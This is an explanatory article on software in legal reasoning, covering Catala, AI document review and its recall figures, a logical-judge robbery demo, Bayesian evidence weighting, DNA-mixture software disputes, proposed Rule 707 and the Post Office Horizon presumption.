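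Published code also needs a clear warning about its limits. Diver discusses a distinction by Matthew Waddington, a supporter of rules as code, between asking what an act says and asking what a person's rights are. A program can help with the first question without answering the second, which may depend on court decisions that the act doesn't mention. Diver accepts that such a tool could help people if they understand that its output is one interpretation, not legal advice. The bankruptcy teams' tools would have needed that warning, though it wouldn't have made up for their wrong answers.

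### Catala puts the lawyer next to the programmer

If coders can't avoid interpreting the law, they can at least do it with a lawyer present and leave a record. Several groups have looked for ways to make turning law into code safer. *Responsible automatically processable regulation* (Guitton, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) focuses on frameworks for evaluating the risks of such projects. The programming language Catala changes how people write the code.

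A Catala file contains the official text of the law, with each piece followed by the matching code. The programmer writes the code while a lawyer watches, explains the text and checks the result. They don't need a separate description of the law, so less can be lost between the lawyer and the programmer.

The language also follows the order in which statutes are usually written, with the general rule first and the exceptions later. Section 121 of the American tax code, the exemption for home sales, sets a limit of $250,000 and then raises it for some married couples. In plain words, the coded rule is:

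```
the tax-free profit is at most $250,000
   exception: at most $500,000
      if a married couple file a joint tax return
      and either of them owned the home for long enough
      and both of them lived in it for long enough
      and neither has used the exemption on another sale
          in the past two years
```

As in PROLEG, the programmer can add a new exception without rewriting the general rule. If two exceptions with different limits apply at once and the programmer hasn't set which has priority, the program reports a conflict and shows where each rule is.

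Writing the code also exposes questions that a reader might skip. "Long enough" means a total of two years out of the last five, but the section doesn't specify how to count them. Catala measures time in days, so somebody has to decide whether two years is always 730 days, or 731 when there is a leap year. An American tax regulation accepts 730 days, but a programmer who reads only the statute wouldn't know that. A tax lawyer might, and their choice would then appear beside the words "2 years", where anyone can find it and object.

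### How well does Catala work?

The best evidence that Catala helps comes from French family benefits. Merigoux and colleagues coded the whole calculation, which depends on 27 articles of the social security code and various government orders. They compared their answers with those of an official online simulator and found no differences. But the simulator didn't cover children in the custody of social services, so they also read its source code, which is part of OpenFisca. They found that the code wrongly applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca corrected the error after they reported it.

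This shows that coding a law a second time can reveal mistakes that ordinary use has missed. A careful team using another language might have found the same mistake, so Catala was not necessarily the reason it was found. The error was in a simulator, so it isn't evidence that any family received the wrong payment.

Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers can check the code. They showed part of the code for section 121 to 18 French law students who had never programmed. The students had 10 minutes to read it, then 15 minutes to ask the developers questions. The developers had planted an error by reversing a comparison, so that "at most" became "at least". Seven students then said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of them had spotted the error.

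The developers found this very encouraging after a two-hour session, and working with foreign tax law made the students' task harder. But five of the seven students who were prepared to vouch for the code had missed a serious mistake in it. Following code is easier than finding its mistakes, and Catala depends on lawyers who can find them. Test cases would help, because a lawyer who calculated the tax on a few invented home sales by hand would probably notice the reversed comparison when the program gave a different answer.

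Working in pairs is also slow. The team needed four two-hour sessions with American tax lawyers to code about 15% of section 121. At that rate the whole section would take more than 50 hours, although the developers expect the rest to be easier. They think a small team could encode all American tax law in a few years, which seems optimistic given the time this section takes.

The Catala project's claims sometimes go further than its evidence. Its website, as quoted by COHUBICOL, says that the language aims for "semantic equivalence with the law itself". The developers have proved mathematically that the main steps of Catala's compiler, which translates Catala code into other programming languages, preserve the code's meaning. But the proof does not cover whether the code matches the statute, so if the lawyer and programmer misread the statute, the compiled program will contain the same mistake.

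Nobody appears to have compared Catala teams with teams that work from a written description. The bankruptcy study weakly suggests that working closely together helps. In the one mixed team that built a correct tool, the law student asked how the program's files fitted together and wrote instructions in a form close to code. The two partners also kept returning to the statute to discuss its meaning. But this was only one team, and it could have succeeded for other reasons, such as having better students.

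Catala's developers intend it mainly for taxes, benefits and similar calculations, where they expect little need for human judgement. A lawyer and a programmer could use it on the bankruptcy rule to separate the three kinds of debt and show which paragraph governs each. But they couldn't work out from the statute whether someone who keeps a pet can claim undue hardship. To code that part honestly, they would have the program stop, show the user the courts' tests and say that a judge will decide.

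## Selecting and weighing evidence by machine

Programs that apply a statute start from established facts. Software can also help establish those facts in two ways. It can choose which material a person will see, as when a search program ranks the 40,000 messages on a robbery defendant's phone. It can also assess what the material proves, such as whether a fingerprint and a witness's testimony together show that a particular man was the robber. Mistakes in choosing material are harder to notice than mistakes in assessing it, because a lawyer can't argue about a message she has never seen.

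### How software sorts documents

Much of the research on selecting evidence comes from American civil cases, in which each side can request relevant documents from the other. A large company may have to review millions of pages to find the documents that fall within a request, which lawyers call responsive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) cites a survey in which this review made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents.

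Technology-assisted review reduces the amount lawyers have to read by having software learn from their decisions. Reviewers read some of the documents and mark each one as responsive or not. The program finds which words and phrases go with each mark, then scores the documents nobody has read. In the older version, lawyers train the program until its predictions match their own decisions on a separate test set, then read only the documents with high scores. In continuous active learning, the program updates its scores as the reviewers work and can keep giving them the documents most likely to be responsive.

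To use a language model, a lawyer writes instructions describing what counts as responsive. She compares the model's labels with human ones on a small set and rewrites the instructions until the labels match well enough.

Two measures show how well any of these methods worked:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents

precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents returned

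Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant to a case. A tool returns 2,000 documents, of which 800 are relevant. Its precision is 800 ÷ 2,000 = 40%, and its recall is 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%. The 98,000 documents it discards include the other 200 relevant ones. The tool has missed a fifth of the relevant documents, but a lawyer who hears that only 0.2% of the discarded documents were relevant may think it missed almost nothing.

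In a real case, nobody knows how many documents are relevant, so lawyers have to estimate recall, often by reading a random sample of the discarded pile. In this example, a sample of 300 would contain no relevant documents more than half the time. That result would show, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 1% of the pile is relevant. But 1% of 98,000 is 980, so the tool could still have missed more relevant documents than it found. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, even a sample of 1,500 gives a recall estimate of 67% with a plausible range from 41% to 83%.

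Still, 80% is good compared with what lawyers used to achieve. In a 1985 experiment, experienced lawyers searching by keyword found about 20% of the responsive documents but believed they had found at least 75%.

### Recent tests of language models

In 2026, Redgrave, an American law firm that specialises in information law, published two tests of Relativity's aiR for Review, a commercial tool that uses a language model to label documents. The first test, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, used 1,600 documents from a client's closed case. Two lawyers who had led the original review decided which were responsive. The tool's recall was 83.9% and its precision 84.7%, although it ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

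These figures depend on whether the lawyers count borderline documents as responsive. The tool marked 368 documents as borderline, and counting them would have raised recall to 96.2% and lowered precision to 58.4%. As with the label "medium risk", a person has to decide which kind of error is worse. The figures also leave out about 6% of the files, which the tool couldn't process because they contained too much text, too little or none.

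The second test compared the tool with the same company's older one, which used active learning with a team of 24 reviewers. Both worked on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the American opioid industry. A document counted as responsive only if it showed that somebody had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded certain federal rules. An expert decided which documents in a random sample of 1,000 met that standard. Keeling, who co-wrote the study, reports the results in *Results Are In* on the vendor's blog.

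| | Language model | Older tool with reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Responsive share of the discarded pile | 1% | 3% |
| Human working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The expert found only 73 responsive documents in the sample, so the recall figures are uncertain. The plausible range is 78% to 94% for the language model and 52% to 75% for the older method.

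A more serious problem, which Cormack and Grossman (2026) point out in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, is that a document found by the older tool counted only if a human reviewer also accepted it, whereas a document found by the language model counted without this check. They recalculated recall from Redgrave's data, using the same rule for both tools.

| Who makes the final decision | Language model | Older tool |
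|---|---:|---:|
| The reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The older tool selected 97.2% of the responsive documents, but that is less impressive given that it selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents in total. Fewer than one in ten of those it selected would have been responsive. Most of the missing responsive documents were lost during review, when reviewers rejected about a third of the responsive documents the tool had selected.

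The reviewers may not have been wrong each time. They rejected some documents that the expert accepted, and he rejected 61% of the documents they accepted. Such disagreement is normal. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both people accepted by the number that at least one of them accepted. In earlier studies, this overlap was 16% to 35% for pairs of professional reviewers, and 60% to 81% when one archivist judged the same documents twice. A recall of 88% therefore means that the software found 88% of the documents that one expert considered responsive.

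Cormack and Grossman also report that an older kind of machine learning, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, did about as well as the language model. They developed that method themselves, so they have an interest in the result, as the vendor does in Redgrave's result. At the team's pace, marking 2,000 documents to train the older method would take people roughly 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 for the language model. That saving is still much smaller than the 98% that Keeling reports.

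The study also showed that a standard quality check can fail badly. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, the human team's check of its discarded documents suggested that the team had found 100% of the responsive material, but the true figure was 64%. The check couldn't detect documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected, which a sample from the whole collection would have included.

Finally, Redgrave showed the expert the language model's reasons for accepting 151 documents that the expert had rejected. The expert changed his mind about ten and moved six more to borderline. Keeling thinks the software helped him notice what he had missed, while Cameron sees automation bias. The expert kept his original view of the other 135, so he wasn't accepting whatever the model wrote, but nobody independent checked whether the ten changes were right. A better test would also give him reasons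 to reject documents he had accepted, and include some deliberately wrong reasons.

American courts approved older kinds of document-review software in 2012 and 2015. According to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), no court had declared it reasonable, as of early 2026, to use generative AI to decide which documents are responsive.

### Why the missing fifth matters to the defence

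Recall gives every relevant document equal weight. If a search in a dispute between two companies finds 800 of 1,000 relevant documents, the 200 it misses may mostly repeat what the others show. But a criminal defendant may need one particular message, and finding a hundred others won't make up for missing it.

The missing fifth of the documents is also unlikely to be random. Software finds documents that resemble its examples or fit its instructions. If a detective asks for messages about the robbery, it will probably return those that mention the shop, a knife or money. The message that places the defendant elsewhere may say only "I'm downstairs, let me in", and matter because of when he sent it and to whom. The tool in Redgrave's first test read only a document's text, so it ignored such details and could miss what a photograph showed. A newer tool might use all this information, but somebody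 would still have to tell it what an alibi would look like in this case.

Reading a sample of the documents the tool discarded gives the defence little protection. The sample can show roughly how much the tool missed, but a lawyer who reads 1,500 of 98,000 discarded documents has only about a 1.5% chance of seeing any particular one.

The defence lawyer can do better by running her own search, as public defenders are eager to do with AI. But if she bases it on the police report, she may repeat the detective's mistake. Cheong and colleagues note that such reports can be incomplete or one-sided. She should start from her client's account of where he was and who was with him. If the robbery happened at nine, she can also read every message from eight to ten without using a relevance score.

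### A logical judge for an Italian robbery

Mascardi, a computer scientist, and Pellegrini, an Italian magistrate, wrote a small program that decides what the evidence proves in one armed robbery case. They based the case on a real one, added some evidence and renamed the people after characters in *Les Misérables*. In May 2020 they showed their "logical judge" to more than 70 magistrates at a training course. *Logical Judges Challenge Human Judges on the Strange Case of B.C.-Valjean* (Mascardi and Pellegrini, 2020) describes the program and the magistrates' reactions.

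Two men enter a supermarket. One of them, wearing a red jacket and a full-face helmet, threatens Enjolras with a gun, hits him and demands money. Enjolras resists, and the men escape on a scooter. The program has to decide whether the man in the red jacket was Valjean.

Under Italian law, a court can infer a fact from circumstantial evidence only if the evidence is "severe, precise and coherent". Roughly, severe evidence points strongly to the fact, precise evidence has no other likely explanation, and coherent evidence fits together. Mascardi and Pellegrini assessed each item themselves.

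| Item | Evidence | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Fantine, a reliable witness, saw the robbers leave at about 15.00 on a scooter and gave its number plate | Does not link Valjean to the robbery by itself |
| E2 | A fingerprint on the scooter's mirror closely matches Valjean's | Severe but not precise, since he could have touched it at another time |
| E3 | Fantine heard the man in the red jacket say "let's go" in the dialect of Reggio Calabria, where Valjean was born | Neither severe nor precise |
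| E4 | Thenardier saw Valjean and another man on the same scooter nearby at 15.05 | Severe and precise when combined with E1, since there was too little time to change drivers |
| E5 | A phone found near the supermarket had recorded Valjean's voice at 14.55 | Severe and precise |

The program identifies Valjean as the robber if at least two pieces of evidence, supported by reliable witnesses, link him to the man in the red jacket and at least one of them is both severe and precise. The magistrates received four questions about the case a week before the course, and the program answered the same questions at the demonstration.

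| Question | Evidence | Was Valjean the man in the red jacket? |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | E1, E2 and E3 | Not proved |
| Q2 | E1 to E4, ignoring the defence's attack on Thenardier | Proved |
| Q3 | E1 to E4, with defence evidence that Thenardier is unreliable | Not proved |
| Q4 | E1, E2, E3 and E5 | Proved |

The first question matches the real case, in which the court acquitted the defendant in 2015. Adding Thenardier's statement turns the acquittal into a conviction. Changing Thenardier's reliability setting from "hi" to "lo" restores the acquittal. The program prints the reasons for its verdict, so anyone can see which item changed the outcome.

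The demonstration shows well how a case can depend on one witness. But the program did very little of the weighing, because its developers had already decided which items were severe, which were precise and which witnesses were reliable. The program can't listen to Thenardier. It also has only two settings for him in this demonstration, "hi" and "lo", so somebody would have to choose one even if he was honest but saw the scooter from far away.

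Some of the paper's assessments are debatable. According to the paper, the recording proves that Valjean was at the scene at the time of the crime. But the phone was found near the supermarket, not in it, and it recorded his voice five minutes before Fantine saw the robbers leave. If Valjean lived next door, the recording would show very little. The program convicts him anyway because its rules use the label "precise" without testing whether it is right.

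The program also requires at least two pieces of evidence, although Mascardi and Pellegrini say that Italian law accepts one if it is severe and precise. The difference doesn't affect any of the four answers, because each conviction rests on several pieces of evidence. But if the recording were the only evidence against Valjean, the program would acquit him, although on their account the law would allow a conviction. Changing one number in the code fixes this, but a magistrate who saw only the four correct answers would have had no reason to ask for the change.

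Mascardi and Pellegrini don't report how the magistrates answered the questions, so the demonstration can't show whether the program and experienced judges agree. A few weeks later they surveyed the magistrates, and 17 replied. Nine thought such programs could give judges significant support in future without ever replacing them, and eight expected the support to be limited. Fourteen were curious about what the programs could and couldn't do, and only one was worried. The magistrates who replied may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. They had also only watched a demonstration of less than two hours and hadn't used the program on their own cases.

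### Giving evidence a weight

Probability theory offers an alternative to labels such as "hi" and "precise". The basic tool is the likelihood ratio, which shows how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for using it, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

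The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose that before hearing any evidence, a court thinks Valjean is as likely to be the robber as each of 100 other men. The prior odds are 1 to 100. Suppose also that there was a 50% chance the robber would say the dialect phrase if he was Valjean, and a 5% chance if he was somebody else. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 5 = 10, so the phrase raises the odds to 10 to 100. That is a probability of about 9%, which is still far from proof.

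A court can then give Thenardier's statement more than two possible weights. If it thinks he is 40 times more likely to make the statement if Valjean is guilty, the odds of guilt rise from 1:10 to 4:1, or 80%. If it thinks he is only twice as likely to, because he often says such things whether or not they are true, the odds become 1:5, or about 17%. It could also choose any ratio in between. These figures are invented, which matters for the objections below.

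### Counting one source twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only if each new ratio takes account of the evidence already considered. Suppose a neighbour says she saw Valjean on the scooter, and a court gives her statement a ratio of 10. A second neighbour says the same, and the court gives her statement a ratio of 10 too. Multiplying the two gives 100, so prior odds of 1 to 100 become even odds, or 50%.

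But suppose the second neighbour saw nothing and is repeating what the first one told him. He would say the same thing whether or not Valjean was on the scooter, so once the court has heard the first neighbour, the second neighbour's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing. The correct combined ratio is 10 × 1 = 10, and the probability is 9%. By treating the statements as independent, the court has counted one sighting twice and made Valjean look far more likely to be guilty.

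Courts have made similar mistakes in real cases. In a robbery trial in Los Angeles in the 1960s, the prosecution multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache, blond hair and a ponytail, and concluded that only 1 couple in 12 million would have them all. The jury convicted the two defendants, who fitted the description. California's supreme court reversed the conviction, partly because the individual figures had no reliable source and the features weren't independent, since a man with a beard is more likely to have a moustache.

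In Britain, a paediatrician testified at Sally Clark's murder trial that 1 baby in 8,543 in a family like hers would die of sudden infant death syndrome. He squared this rate to get 1 in 73 million for the deaths of both her sons. Squaring assumes that the deaths were independent, but shared genes or surroundings may put both children in a family at risk. Clark was convicted, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

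The logical judge can make a related mistake. Fantine is the source of both the number plate and the dialect phrase, so if she is lying or confused, both may be wrong. The rule requires two pieces of evidence but, as Mascardi and Pellegrini describe it, lets both come from the same source. Search software can add to the problem by returning one rumour from ten group chats, which makes it look as if ten people knew something.

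### Are the numbers worth having?

The best argument for Bayesian models is that they expose gaps in people's reasoning. Anyone who gives the recording a likelihood ratio has to ask how likely a phone near the supermarket was to pick up Valjean's voice if he was innocent. That raises the question of whether he lived nearby, which the label "precise" hides. A Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which facts and pieces of evidence affect one another, can also make it clear that two statements came from the same witness.

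In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, Meester (2019), a mathematician who advises Dutch courts, agrees that Bayesian thinking can help people avoid ignoring connections between pieces of evidence or assuming that there are only two possible explanations. But he objects to putting numbers on a whole case. He discusses two attempts to do this for the Simonshaven case, a Dutch homicide in which the alternative suspect was a man in the bushes. One of the researchers estimated that a bundle of evidence was five times more likely if the defendant was guilty, and Meester asks why the number should be 5 rather than 25 or 2.

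The choice of likelihood ratios can determine the outcome of a case. With prior odds of guilt of 1 to 1,000 and six independent pieces of evidence, the probability of guilt is about 94% if each piece has a likelihood ratio of 5, but about 6% if each has a ratio of 2. Few people could explain why a witness's statement should have a ratio of 5 rather than 2.

Small differences in probability matter most when the evidence would be rare if the defendant were innocent. If a piece of evidence is certain to appear when the defendant is guilty and has a 1% chance of appearing when the defendant is innocent, the likelihood ratio is 100. Lowering the 1% to 0.1% raises the ratio to 1,000, although hardly anyone could tell from experience which of the two figures is right. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013), which draws on decades of such calculations, reports that tiny changes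 in the inputs can sometimes change a ratio drastically, while in other cases large changes hardly matter.

Supporters can partly answer this objection by using a range instead of a single number and testing whether the conclusion still holds. If Valjean's probability of guilt stayed below 20% for every reasonable estimate, the court would learn something useful without knowing the exact figure. Meester replies that such tests usually vary the numbers within one network, while another team would have drawn a different network, as happened with the two teams in the Simonshaven case. The tests can still be useful, but a narrow range of results can give false confidence.

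By the time Meester wrote, Dutch courts had rejected Bayesian reports on whole cases at least five times. One court warned that numbers create an impression of objectivity. Meester fears that these failures will make judges distrust probability even where it works well, as in estimating how common a DNA profile is. Experts can base that estimate on population data, but nobody has such data for a question like how often an innocent man's voice is heard on a phone near a supermarket.

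It therefore matters what the model covers and who supplies the numbers, and Di Bello separates these questions in *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence*. An expert can give a likelihood ratio for one piece of evidence without estimating the probability of guilt. Mortera and Dawid (2008) explain in *Probability and evidence* that forensic experts are often instructed to do this because prior odds can reasonably differ between jurors. This keeps the expert from deciding the whole case, but jurors must then multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio, a calculation few of them will have practised.

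Another option is to rank explanations without giving them exact probabilities. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* (Verheij, 2019) uses a formal model that orders the possible combinations of events and evidence and can work with or without numbers. Meester similarly helps judges mainly with the logic of a case and uses numbers only when they are well founded and relevant. In Valjean's case, such an adviser could tell the court, without using numbers, that two of the clues come from Fantine and that the recording means little if he lived next door.

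## What software-produced evidence tells jurors

Jurors usually see only a program's result, such as the face match in the robbery case. If a human examiner had compared the pictures, the defence lawyer could ask her how often she makes mistakes and whether the detective had told her whom he suspected, and the jurors could watch her answer. With software, the lawyer has to question the person who ran it, who may not know how it works.

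One advantage of software is that anyone with access can run the same program on thousands of pairs of photographs with known answers, or repeat the comparison with one setting changed. A human examiner who has seen the suspect's face can't forget it and start again. But these tests help jurors only if somebody runs them and tells jurors the results.

### What DNA-mixture software computes

Forensic laboratories identify people from short stretches of DNA that vary in length from person to person. At each tested place on the genome, called a locus, a person has two versions, one from each parent. These appear as peaks on a chart, so one person's DNA gives one or two peaks per locus, and the analyst can compare them with the defendant's by eye.

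Mixtures of DNA from more than one person are harder to interpret. Suppose a mixture from two people shows peaks at one locus for versions 11, 14 and 17. One person might have 11 and 14 and the other 14 and 17, or one might have 11 and 14 and the other two copies of 17. If both people left similar amounts of DNA, a tall peak at 14 favours the first explanation and a tall peak at 17 the second. With very little DNA, a real version may leave no visible peak, and a small peak may be noise. According to *First impressions matter*, a study of fingerprint analysis that also recounts the history of DNA profiling, analysts might not know whether a mixture came from four people, five or six. Earlier statistical workarounds could be biased if the analyst settled on one interpretation before calculating.

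Before running probabilistic genotyping software, the analyst decides which peaks are genuine and, usually, how many people contributed. The program then tries many combinations of DNA profiles and calculates how well each would explain the peaks. It uses these results to compare two hypotheses, that the defendant contributed to the mixture and that an unknown person did instead. The result is a likelihood ratio, which is above 1 if the peaks favour the first hypothesis and below 1 if they favour the second. *When algorithms testify*, a review of such software, stresses that the analyst still makes important decisions in this process.

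### Two programs test the same plastic bag

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, compared the two most used programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, on one sample from a real case. The sample came from a plastic bag that had held the drugs a California man was charged with possessing. Both programs' results supported the view that his DNA was not in the mixture. But STRmix calculated that the DNA results were 24 times more probable if he hadn't contributed, while TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

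The difference could matter to a jury. Suppose that, based on the other evidence, the jurors put the odds that the man's DNA was on the bag at 10 to 1. After STRmix's result, the odds would fall to 10 to 24, a probability of about 29%. After TrueAllele's lowest figure, the probability would be less than 1 in 100,000. A juror could also misread STRmix's figure as a 1 in 25 chance that the DNA was his, which would ignore the other evidence.

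Thompson went through the sample locus by locus and traced the gap to several choices in the software and its use. The programs modelled the data differently, estimated differently how much DNA each person had contributed, and used different thresholds for ignoring small peaks. At some loci, TrueAllele assigned a ratio by what Thompson calls an ad hoc procedure. He concludes that the results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

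Both developers replied that the main cause was the threshold, the height below which peaks are ignored. Laboratories measure peak height in relative fluorescence units (rfu). The laboratory using STRmix ignored peaks below 40 rfu, which left 24 peaks, while TrueAllele used 210 peaks. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) reran STRmix with other thresholds and reported this in a letter, *Commentary on: Thompson WC*. Perlin, the lead author, works for TrueAllele's developer.

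| STRmix threshold (rfu) | Peaks used | How many times more probable the peaks are if the man did not contribute |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (used in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

With a threshold of 10 rfu, STRmix's result is close to the lower end of TrueAllele's, so the threshold explains most of the gap. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks but made the evidence in the man's favour about six times weaker, so Perlin and colleagues' summary that more data gave more information is too simple. They also deny that the procedure was ad hoc, saying that TrueAllele's lower limit on the ratio came from a validation study.

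STRmix's developers agree about the cause but not the remedy. In *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), they explain that laboratories set the threshold well above the noise because accepting a false peak usually does much more harm than missing a faint real one. They reran the sample at 25 rfu as an experiment and got a figure of about 125,000. They don't think the two programs' closer agreement at low thresholds shows that those thresholds are right. The laboratory had set the 40 rfu threshold earlier, when it tested its equipment, so the analyst in the case did not choose it.

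A lawyer who cross-examined that analyst could therefore have learned why he assumed two contributors, but would have had more trouble learning the full range around his result. He testified that he assumed two because he saw no sign of a third, a clear answer that another expert could dispute. His report gave only the end of the range most favourable to the defendant, and Thompson objects that this risks overstating the evidence. STRmix doesn't show users the other end, although its developers can calculate it and the court had both figures.

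### Should jurors hear more than one number?

Thompson recommends rerunning STRmix with different thresholds in cases like this and reporting any large differences. The developers strongly disagree. They say that a few reruns, each with an upper limit, a lower limit and a best estimate, could leave the analyst with 12 numbers and no way to tell which is best. Analysts might also choose the number that suits their side.

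This is a good argument against letting analysts choose a threshold after seeing the results, but a weaker one for hiding how much the threshold matters. A laboratory could decide in advance which reruns to do with faint samples and report all the results, along with the one it normally relies on. Jurors still wouldn't know which figure was right, but they would know not to treat 24 or 1.2 million as a precise measurement.

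Thompson and the people who replied to him were all partisans. He had advised the prosecution, which wanted to keep the STRmix result out of court, and they develop the two programs. The case never reached a jury. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge, and the man accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

Programs may also give conflicting results about whether the evidence incriminates someone at all. In an earlier New York case, according to the STRmix developers' reply, STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of the suspect's DNA being under the victim's fingernails. Perlin said in an email that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match. The STRmix developers think a difference in thresholds could again explain this.

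Other comparisons are more reassuring. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of methods for separating mixtures, reports that STRmix and an open-source program, EuroForMix, generally gave ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other. A study of 2,825 mixtures in 31 laboratories found that STRmix performed consistently. Large disagreements may therefore mostly affect samples with very little DNA, where analysts most need the software.

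Two programs that agree could both be making the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that they're accurate. STRmix's developers borrow a comparison with two weather forecasters who disagree. It helps to know that one has been right on 90% of days and the other on 50%, but not to know only that they disagree. Thompson also wants the programs tested on mixtures from known people, as long as the samples closely resemble the evidence in the case. Jurors could learn little about a faint trace on a plastic bag from a program's good record on large, clean samples.

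### Do jurors trust software too much?

Runyon (2025) writes in *AI evidence in jury trials* that jurors tend to treat AI output as factual. This is a plausible opinion, not an experimental result. The Los Angeles jury that convicted a couple after hearing the figure of 1 in 12 million shows that jurors can accept bad statistics, but a person presented that figure, so the case doesn't show that jurors trust a machine more than an expert. Some jurors might even distrust a well-tested DNA program because they have seen a chatbot invent things.

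A useful experiment would show mock jurors the same robbery trial and randomly vary whether a program or a human examiner reported the face match, whether the defence cross-examined someone about the program's mistakes, and whether the judge gave a warning. Most importantly, some jurors would get a match from a reliable program and others from an unreliable one. If a warning reduced convictions equally in both groups, it would have made jurors more suspicious without helping them tell good evidence from bad, which counting guilty verdicts alone would not show.

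### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, the judge is supposed to keep unreliable expert evidence from the jury. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to help the jury, rest on enough facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. But a party might offer a program's output without an expert. For example, a detective could testify that the software had picked out the defendant's face.

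Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to such output if, in the words quoted by Law360, it "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". The rule exempts basic scientific instruments. A thermometer is clearly exempt and a face-matching program presumably isn't, but lawyers could argue about many devices in between.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, supports having a rule. Some critics feared that it would make AI evidence without a human expert more common, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If she is right, the proposal would add a check where there may be none. Even so, some lawyers might treat a rule about evidence without experts as permission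 to leave the expert out.

According to Williams (2026) in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem. The American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that it was too broad (Williams, 2026).

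NACDL, the main association of American criminal defence lawyers, warned in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that adopting the text now could lock outdated ideas about technology into the rules for years, and that states would probably copy them. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness argued that Rule 702 describes what a human expert should do, so each judge would have to work out what it means for a model. The witness wanted the committee to write a separate standard for machines.

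The proposal would also make little difference to DNA mixture evidence, because an analyst normally presents the result and Rule 702 then applies. In the plastic bag case, the prosecution obtained a hearing under existing rules on whether to exclude the STRmix evidence, although the judge never decided the question. The harder problem was that a qualified expert presented one of several numbers the same program could have produced.

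The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments on proposed Rule 707 and held two hearings. In May 2026 it revised the text but did not recommend adopting it, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). It planned to study the rule further along with deepfakes, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) mentions a small conference planned for the autumn. The US District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026) does not include Rule 707 among the proposals open for comment. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

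### English courts presume that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. Parliament repealed that requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, on the advice of the Law Commission.

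That first piece of evidence is hard to get. The Post Office's branches used Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu. Horizon showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office treated them as signs of theft by the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft and false accounting in cases based on Horizon data. Many pleaded guilty, so no jury heard their cases.

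A sub-postmaster who was sure she hadn't taken the money could say so, but she couldn't show where the program had gone wrong. The Post Office and Fujitsu had the system and its records. In March 2026, Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, asked how anyone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that produced it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

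DIGIT, a technology news site, reports the government's view that the injustices came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, not from the presumption. The government also argues that changing the presumption wouldn't stop a party from misleading a court. The government is partly right, because under the old law a dishonest organisation could still have assured the court that Horizon worked. But it would have had to give evidence for this in every case, and the defence could have questioned that evidence before the court accepted the figures.

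Restoring the old law could also slow the courts down, because most criminal cases now involve phones, cameras or other devices, and every one of them would have to be proved to work. *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025) attributes this concern to the ministry. One solution is to separate messages that a person wrote from evidence that software generated. A text saying "I'm downstairs, let me in" mostly needs proof of who sent it and when, while a shortfall calculated by an accounting system needs proof that the calculation was right.

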